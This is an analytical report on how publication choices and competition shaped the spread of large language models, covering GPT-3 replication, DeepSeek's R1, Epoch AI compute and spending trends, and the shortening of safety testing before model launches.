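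Salaries and data cost much less than computing. On an average GPT-3-like project, computing cost about 16 times as much as the developers' salaries. But experienced engineers were hard to find, and Cottier ranked the shortage of expertise as the next largest obstacle. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the two years after GPT-3 had come from an AI company with more than $10 million, working alone or with academic or government partners.

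EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 without a large budget. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the group free computing as a test of CoreWeave's hardware, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI instead released a 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. Sid Black, one of its main developers, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skills to replicate GPT-3 if given enough chips. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic, because training at full size would have exposed problems the team had not yet faced.

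Google and DeepMind faced neither obstacle and mainly needed convincing that such models were useful. Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities also sped up imitation across the whole field, more than donated computing or open-source training tools did. OpenAI had tried to avoid that publicity by making the paper deliberately dull and publishing no blog post with it. For more than six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. OpenAI then largely undid its precaution by selling access, and searches peaked in July 2020, after users of the paid interface had begun posting demonstrations.

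Cottier also estimated how much each kind of information had affected rivals.

| What OpenAI published or withheld | Who it affected | Estimated effect (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 and its success | DeepMind and Google | Work brought forward by 6 months (1–18 months) |
| Training settings, published | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of computing costs saved (1–20%) |
| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months' delay (1–6 months) |
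| Training code, withheld | Meta | 2 weeks' delay (1–6 weeks) |
| Dataset and the code to prepare it, withheld | EleutherAI | 4 weeks' delay (1–10 weeks) |

One researcher estimates that missing code delayed EleutherAI longer than Meta, which had more engineers to write its own. Secrecy about technical details therefore held back the weaker imitators most, while the strongest gained most from knowing that GPT-3 worked. These estimates are best guesses with very wide ranges, but the difference between the six-month effect and the two-week one is large enough to take seriously.

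### How much does the six-month estimate prove?

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have needed about six months to find the same results, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He based this estimate on the same reasoning as the figure in the first row of the table, so it is not independent support for that figure.

He began by asking when people in the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, and combined three answers. Extending the average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's publication. He gave this a weight of 30%. The largest models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted, however, and allowing for that reduced the gap to 2 months. He gave this answer a weight of 50%. The remaining 20% went to a researcher's remark that GPT-3 had probably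 pushed other laboratories towards scaling about 12 months early. The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He estimated from this that GPT-3 arrived 11 months ahead of expectations. He lowered the figure to six months when estimating the effect on rivals, partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018. He also considered the view of Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising.

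The result is sensitive to the weights. With equal weights, the three answers average 13 months. The answer given half the weight came from a rough visual inspection of a graph, and Cottier acknowledged that he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time. The range of 1 to 18 months is therefore more informative than the central figure. Publishing GPT-3 may have hardly mattered to the race, or it may have greatly sped up OpenAI's rivals.

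Some evidence suggests that rivals were not about to produce a model like GPT-3 on their own. Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3, although by Cottier's estimates a year was more than enough time to build one, so most of the rival projects probably started after GPT-3 became known. DeepMind fits this pattern less well, because Irving told Cottier that work leading to Gopher had begun earlier. Turc thought someone would inevitably have reached the same scale, but she could not guess when.

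The same uncertainty affects how much a developer achieves by delaying publication. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared. Testing the model and writing the paper needed about three months, so OpenAI could have published four months sooner. By similar reasoning, DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

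If a rival starts work only after learning of a published model, each month of delay in publication postpones the rival's own model by about a month, but a rival that has already started loses much less time. Cottier thought the two delays had probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, though he did not calculate by how much.

An OpenAI staff member told another researcher that delaying GPT-3 was something the company could do about the risks of artificial general intelligence, but added that a few months "doesn't really count". A senior member of the company described the tension of waiting when another group might publish first. The first comparable model was still a year from being announced, so OpenAI had more time than it feared.

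### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. In September 2024 it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not explain the training method in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

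DeepSeek first tested whether reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of good reasoning, could teach a model to reason. It started with its own pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used a training method called GRPO. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used simple rules to reward correct answers, working code and the right format.

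Under GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training software compares each attempt with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly the software encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A_i is then about +1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two right attempts. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

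The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it mixed languages, because the pretrained model had learned from text in several, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek dealt with this in four stages:

1. It trained the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for sticking to one language.
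3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material such as writing tasks, and trained on the result, about 800,000 examples in total.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a wider range of requests, this time also rewarding answers that people would prefer.

OpenAI hid o1's long chains of reasoning, which would have stopped rivals from using them as training examples. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a rival could manage without them. DeepSeek still had to work out the reward rules and the order of the training stages, with little help from OpenAI's announcement.

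DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning before o1 came out. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. At least part of R1 was therefore parallel work. The launch of o1 may still have persuaded DeepSeek to put more money and people into an approach that it now knew could succeed. A dated training plan from the summer of 2024 would show how much of the work DeepSeek had intended to do without o1.

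### Why a short gap is weak evidence of copying

| Original model | Comparable model that outsiders could get | Gap | What the follower already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | About 6 months | Grover's code and free computing from Google |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B | 23 months | Meta's engineers, and open-source training tools |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | A training method and its own pretrained model |

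The gaps between these releases and rivals' matching models do not shrink steadily. GPT-2 was cheap enough for students to copy, while GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. DeepSeek could follow o1 quickly partly because it had existing work to build on. The gap between two announcements reflects both how long a rival spent catching up and how much work it had done before the first announcement.

Shared details are better evidence of copying than how quickly a rival released its model. EleutherAI took its training settings from GPT-3 because it lacked the resources to search for its own. DeepMind's Gopher, like GPT-3, was trained on too little text for its size, a mistake that two laboratories working independently would be less likely to share. At most, this shows that GPT-3 influenced how DeepMind built Gopher. It doesn't establish when DeepMind would have built a large model without GPT-3.

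### Leading laboratories now give away less

In all nine cases Cottier studied, laboratories published details of the model's design, training process and settings, even when they kept the weights and code private. He thought they did this partly to make their results credible and partly to attract researchers, who want their work to be known.

He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive to protect their lead and commercial property, attract less attention from regulators, and reduce misuse. OpenAI has become more secretive. It published GPT-3's size and training settings in 2020, but refused to disclose GPT-4's size or training compute in 2023 and withheld most of o1's method in 2024.

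Keeping methods secret can give a lab a large advantage. Cottier calculated that DeepMind's Chinchilla findings cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. DeepMind published the findings, so its competitors could make the same saving. If it had kept them secret, it could have trained equally good models with much less computing than its rivals for as long as the secret held.

Developers further from the lead have had reasons to publish their models. Meta presented OPT-175B as a response to restricted access, and BigScience, an international research collaboration, presented its BLOOM model the same way when it released the weights in 2022. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of how it trained the model, so after January 2025 other developers could start from DeepSeek's method to build a reasoning model, regardless of what OpenAI kept secret.

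## Whether compute, spending and capability changed course after ChatGPT

If ChatGPT set off the race, something measurable should have grown faster after its release in November 2022 than before. The fullest records of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the figures because many developers no longer publish them. By its estimates, the compute used in the largest training runs grew at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT, while growth in spending and revenue sped up sharply. Capability also began to improve faster, but only in 2024.

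### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, the calculation is the familiar one of six operations per parameter per token. When it doesn't, Epoch AI can work from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Epoch estimated GPT-4's compute from hardware and training time and got 2.1 × 10^25 operations. To illustrate the method with made-up inputs, suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip achieves 35% of its peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second. The total is about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Small changes in the assumptions affect this total, which would be 2.6 × 10^25 if the chips achieved 50% of their peak speed.

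For models whose developers disclose neither kind of detail, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches another model's scores. Epoch tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because longer reasoning also raises their scores.

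### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to Grok-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, after training it with about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. It released GPT-4 about 2.8 years later, in March 2023, with about 2 × 10^25. The growth factor per year is

(2 × 10^25 / 3.1 × 10^23)^(1/2.8) = 64.5^(1/2.8) ≈ 4.4

In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That is 23 times GPT-4's compute after 1.93 years:

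23^(1/1.93) ≈ 5.1

Schulman says OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't have influenced the first growth rate. The second rate is slightly higher, as expected if early releases started the race, but the difference is too small to trust. Epoch AI's capability data dates Grok-3 to April 2025, and using that date lowers the second rate to about 4.5. An error in the figure for GPT-4's compute would matter more because it would affect both rates, since GPT-4 ends the first period and begins the second.

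| GPT-4's true compute | Growth per year, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Growth per year, GPT-4 to Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

If the estimate for GPT-4 is twice too high, growth doubled after GPT-4. If it is half the true figure, growth slowed markedly.

### What the larger dataset shows

In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted trends to the "notable" models in its database, meaning those that researchers cite heavily, set records, matter historically or have many users. It looked separately at frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

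| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 | 1.5–11.8 |
| Frontier models | After 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5 | 4–6 |

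Growth in the compute used to train frontier models slowed years before ChatGPT. Epoch found one slowdown among all frontier models around 2018 and another among the largest language models around mid-2020. It suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale them up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 operations, developers needed large dedicated clusters. Training compute grew faster for language models than for the rest of the field until around GPT-3, when language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

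One of Epoch's fits is weak evidence for the release claim, even though its best date for a jump in the trend for all notable language models was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The 90% interval for that date ran from January 2018 to November 2023, and the fit scored worse than a plain straight line once Epoch penalised it for its extra complexity. The fit is also almost no help in estimating growth after ChatGPT, because its estimate of 71-fold a year had an interval from about 4-fold to nearly 10,000-fold.

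Google is a more focused test because it reacted so strongly to ChatGPT. From PaLM in April 2022 to Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the compute of its largest model grew about sixfold a year. Epoch checked whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration at Google DeepMind and found no decisive evidence. The model was about as large as one would expect from the company's earlier growth. Google rushed to launch Bard, but there is little sign that it trained a much larger model than it otherwise would have.

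These results don't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on training compute. For the period from February 2022, the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is so wide that growth could have more than doubled without Epoch detecting it. A later Epoch AI summary estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6, but it gives one rate for the whole period. Data on closed frontier models have also been limited since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so there is less evidence about training compute for the period when spending is highest.

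### Capital spending changed course in 2024

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their combined capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment of every kind. The 2026 figure must be partly a forecast, since Vanguard published it before the year ended.

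| Year | Capital spending (billion dollars) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |

Spending grew by an average of 17% a year from 2020 to 2023 and 64% a year from 2023 to 2025. John Dinsdale, an analyst at the research firm SRG, told Channel Dive that hyperscalers' capital spending had "ballooned" since ChatGPT and the "AI fever" that followed. In Vanguard's figures, the change came a year later, after total spending fell slightly in 2023.

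Forecasters kept underestimating the rise. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected $770 billion simply by extending growth of 70% a year. First-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, close to the $155.1 billion this trend implied, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But Epoch's trend line begins in the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, so although it describes growth since then very well, it can't show whether anything changed at that point.

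Total spending can also bend upward while AI spending keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on other things, while their AI spending starts at $5 billion and doubles every year. The total grows by about 5% in the first year and 44% in the fifth. The scaling claim could explain part of Vanguard's series this way.

A steady plan to scale up has more trouble explaining chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A steady plan would not produce a burst like that. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, while the hyperscalers' total spending was flat, so some of these companies probably moved money from other projects to AI chips. Part of the jump in capacity came from Nvidia's new H100 chip, which is much faster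 than its predecessor, but a better chip doesn't by itself explain why customers wanted so many at once.

### OpenAI's revenue changed course at once

OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, a year that included ChatGPT's first month (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). By the end of 2023, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year (Epoch AI, *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024*, 2025). ChatGPT's influence is clearest in revenue because it was the product people paid for, although GPT-4 made it worth more.

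OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to estimates by You and Bye. Anthropic reportedly accounted for about $65 billion of the August total. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share. You and Bye think coding agents may explain the latest jump, much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain the first.

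Revenue and capital spending could change course while training compute did not, because training frontier models uses only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half. The rest served other AI companies, cloud customers and systems such as the one that chooses Instagram posts for users. The five developers also used much of their own share to answer customers' questions. A data-centre boom is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT created demand, but poor evidence that it made the largest training runs grow faster.

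### More developers reached GPT-4's scale

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, about half of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 was the first. The models came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. Mistral and xAI did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The count would have risen even without ChatGPT, because a training run of a fixed size gets cheaper over time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Dividing the second number by the first suggests that each year a dollar bought about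 1.8 times as much training compute as the year before. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2022 would cost around $16 million by 2025.

At a lower compute threshold, growing numbers of developers were already following GPT-3's example before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted five models above 10^23 operations by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 more that had probably crossed that threshold. The number rose more than sixfold in the two years before ChatGPT became well known. In roughly the next two, it rose between four- and sevenfold, depending on how many of the 94 probable models are included.

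### How the Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

No single test can measure AI progress over many years, because older models fail the hard tests and newer ones get nearly full marks on the easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by estimating a model's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

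p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model two units above has an 88% chance. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both, because the results of those other models show how hard one test is relative to the other.

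Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Individual scores are quite uncertain. The original GPT-4, for instance, scores 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

The formula also determines what counts as an equal step in ability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ and points out that a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as one from 85 to 100. It also argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models available at the time. If people write tests for the skills that developers are working on, progress will look faster than it would across all skills.

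### Why capability sped up in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came about 17 months after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on a separate measure from METR, which is based on how long a task takes a skilled person.

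The index can't show whether capability also changed course in November 2022. Epoch extended it back only to December 2021, less than a year before ChatGPT, and warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The index does show that no surge followed straight away. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to beat the March 2023 version of GPT-4, nearly a year later and by only 0.3 points. Nvidia's AI sales quadrupled over this period, though many of the new chips would have reached developers too late to affect those models.

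Reasoning models are the best explanation for the speedup in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced o1 that September, while models without this kind of reasoning have advanced by only 6. Epoch AI also tested eight curves on four measures of progress, and on three of them a separate straight line for each kind of model performed best. Reasoning models' performance jumped immediately, then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models.

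Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't used reinforcement learning to prepare models for such conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress in other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

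The estimated turning point in April came five months before o1, which seems to count against this explanation. But Epoch AI's break is a change of slope, and o1 also brought a sudden jump. Fitting two connected straight lines to data with a jump may put the bend somewhat before the jump. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method estimates a single turning point, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

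More money alone can't easily explain the acceleration, because it should also have sped up progress in models without reasoning. Grok-3 took about 23 times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 139. DeepSeek's R1, which isn't among the models that Epoch places above 10^25 operations, scored 140. Their intervals overlap, so neither was clearly better, but R1 used reasoning to reach a similar score without a record-sized training run. Developers still needed money to run reinforcement learning on a large scale, and after 2023 a growing part of it came from customers.

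The larger number of rivals is a weaker explanation for faster progress. Of the 13 record scores that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI set ten, Google two and Anthropic one. Most new developers were therefore catching up rather than advancing the frontier, although they may have pushed OpenAI to move faster. More frequent releases could also make progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI tested for this by filling in values between releases, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

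AI help with research came too late to explain a change in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. METR's finding about the faster pace at Anthropic dates from November 2026, and METR admitted, as Globaia notes, that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The public index doesn't yet show a second acceleration. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. METR's estimate includes unreleased models, so a further speedup could still appear in the index when companies release them.

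### Speeding up a trend or keeping it alive

A release can affect a trend by keeping it going, and a graph of the trend would look the same if the release had no effect. ChatGPT made no difference to compute if compute would have kept growing 4.4-fold a year anyway, but it had a large effect if growth would otherwise have slowed to twofold because nobody wanted to pay.

Training becomes very expensive even if its cost grows at a constant rate. At 2.4-fold a year, a training run that cost $12 million in 2020, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, would cost about $166 million in 2023, $2.3 billion in 2026 and $13 billion in 2028. Better chips help, but Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in frontier training compute to using more chips, which developers have to buy or rent.

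Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET forecast in 2022 that growth in training compute would run into cost limits. Their concern was reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020. At that rate, with each dollar buying 1.8 times as much compute every year, the cost of a training run would have risen from $12 million in 2020 to around $36 billion in 2026. Growth did slow, and Epoch notes that Lohn found in 2023 that the slowdown had begun after about 2017. But training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year, and by 2026 budgets had reached levels that would have seemed implausible in 2022.

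Google and Amazon could have paid for several more years of rising training costs without ChatGPT. If a training run cost $12 million in 2020 and costs rose 2.4-fold a year, a run in 2025 would cost about $1 billion. Preliminary experiments and failed runs might raise the total to about $4 billion, since OpenAI spent roughly four times as much on all the computing for GPT-3 as on the final run. Amazon's operations alone brought in $148.5 billion over the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web. It is much less certain that Amazon's managers would have spent billions on language models without a popular product to point to. Google also had the money in 2020, but its leaders turned down Dean's proposal for one giant model.

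OpenAI and Anthropic had far less choice. Microsoft was already discussing more funding for OpenAI before ChatGPT, so a successor to GPT-4 might well have gone ahead without ChatGPT's release. Later generations would have been harder to finance from revenue of $28 million a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By then its sales exceeded that spending, and customers were paying for much of its growth.

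Grok-3 is another sign that ChatGPT helped to sustain the growth in training compute. It is the last point on the trend line that seems to show ChatGPT had no effect, yet it came from xAI, a company that ChatGPT helped to bring into existence. Musk began recruiting for xAI within three months of ChatGPT's launch, and two years later Grok-3 was the largest model that Epoch AI could identify. Without it, the largest model in Epoch's data by February 2025 would be GPT-4.5, at about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and growth since GPT-4 would fall from 5.1-fold to about 1.8-fold a year. This comparison depends on an estimate for GPT-4.5 that may be much too low. Epoch inferred the model's compute from its test scores, and elsewhere on the same page it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models.

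Confidence in scaling also wavered at times. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from autumn 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs, and the disappointment after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At that point, investors might have stopped funding a laboratory with no customers. But OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year, and it had reasoning models to spend the money on.

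Epoch AI finds that hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, though it may become one later. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

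The companies could be spending ahead of their income because they expect customers to come, because they fear a rival will have more chips, or both. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that demand was real. But rising prices don't show how much of that demand came from customers rather than from laboratories trying to outbuild each other.

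## How rivalry changed release dates and safety testing

A company that fears a rival can train its next model sooner, launch a finished model sooner, or test a model for less time before launch. Training takes months to prepare, so a company can't bring it forward within a week of a rival's announcement. It can move a launch just by deciding to, and once managers have fixed the date, testers get whatever time is left. Most of the evidence that companies have hurried since 2023 is about launches and tests.

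### GPT-4's six months and GPT-4o's week

GPT-4 had about six months of testing before its release in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. This fits the known dates, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, so it had the model for at least three and a half months before releasing it.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had far less time for safety testing. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report the Sun Journal reprinted, that safety team members felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

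OpenAI disputed part of this. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team said one week was enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

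The team had agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but probably not the launch date. The plan was a sensible precaution if the earlier version was safe, and it also shows how firmly the leaders had fixed the date.

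The two periods measure different things: GPT-4's six months cover most or all of the time between training and release, while GPT-4o's week covers one set of tests on the final version. OpenAI says that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that weaknesses they found in earlier versions helped it design further tests, so testing took longer than a week in total. But the final version can behave differently from earlier ones, and testers had only that week to check it for differences.

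It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the rush. Claude 3 Opus had passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index 74 days before GPT-4o came out, so OpenAI had a reason to respond. But none of the people quoted in the report connected the May date to a particular competitor. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He was describing a period when GPT-4 still led the index. A company can miss its own safety standards because it wants to meet a release date, even when it is well ahead.

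### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short safety tests like GPT-4o's had become normal practice at OpenAI. The company had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM says that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one who called the change "reckless" because more powerful models need more caution. Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups were testing less thoroughly and with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). When a journalist asked about the report soon afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

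All these articles rely on the same newspaper report. Still, eight people's accounts of a general practice are better evidence than three people's accounts of one launch, and OpenAI's representative had conceded that the timing was short in the earlier case.

Faster testing can have innocent reasons, but automation does not seem to fully explain it here, because the newspaper's sources said the tests had also become less thorough. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, while human experts would need weeks. A team can also do more of the work before the final model is ready, as OpenAI's testers did with their rehearsals.

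Smaller updates are another possible explanation, since it makes little sense to repeat every test at full length on a model that barely differs from the last one. Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in between, an average of one new model every 52 days. If it had held each model for six months, three newer ones would have been finished before the first was released.

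But small changes add up. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, a gain of more than half a year's progress at the recent rate. If each of the five successors had a week of testing, to take the reported figure as an example, the whole gain would have had five weeks of testing, compared with about 26 for GPT-4 alone. A small improvement might also enable a model to help with a weapon, if earlier versions had been failing at only one step.

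### How short a lead has become

A company with a long lead can test a model for months and still launch first. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 352 days after its release. If OpenAI spent six months testing it before release, nobody released a better model until about a year and a half after GPT-4's training ended.

No later model has led for as long as GPT-4 did. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead changes three or four times in six months, so a developer that spent six months testing its best model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would usually launch it after others had passed it.

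The count makes the contest between companies look closer than it was, because it includes times when a company replaced its own model. OpenAI did this often, as when o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Only three of the 13 record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 came from other companies. Each of those three can account for at most two changes of company, one when it took the record and one when it lost it, so OpenAI replaced its own model in at least six of the 12 changes.

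Many of the lead changes were also tiny. Epoch ranks models by their central scores and counts any improvement. The top score rises about 14 points a year and the lead changes about seven times a year, so the average step is only two points, while the 90% intervals around recent scores are seven or more points wide. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the count as evidence of much fiercer competition, but also notes that each new leader improves on the last by less than GPT-4 did. More frequent launches would shorten the average lead even if no company were worried about another.

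The gap between different companies' best models is a better guide to the pressure to release. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to *Jaeho Lee*, an Epoch AI page of that researcher's findings. At 14 points a year, two points is about 52 days of progress. OpenAI would have had to accept that Anthropic might catch up during an extra two months of testing.

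### Anthropic's ten-day delay

Anthropic faced such a choice in February 2025, when it was hurrying to keep up with competitors who were also rushing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release when senior members of the safety team told Amodei that, without the right safeguards, someone could use the model to help create bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

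Anthropic held up the release of a Claude model for ten days after worrying results from a controlled trial, according to Hvylya's summary of a 2026 investigation by TIME. Five members of the team that looks for dangerous abilities in Claude studied the results for hours but still could not tell whether the model was safe.

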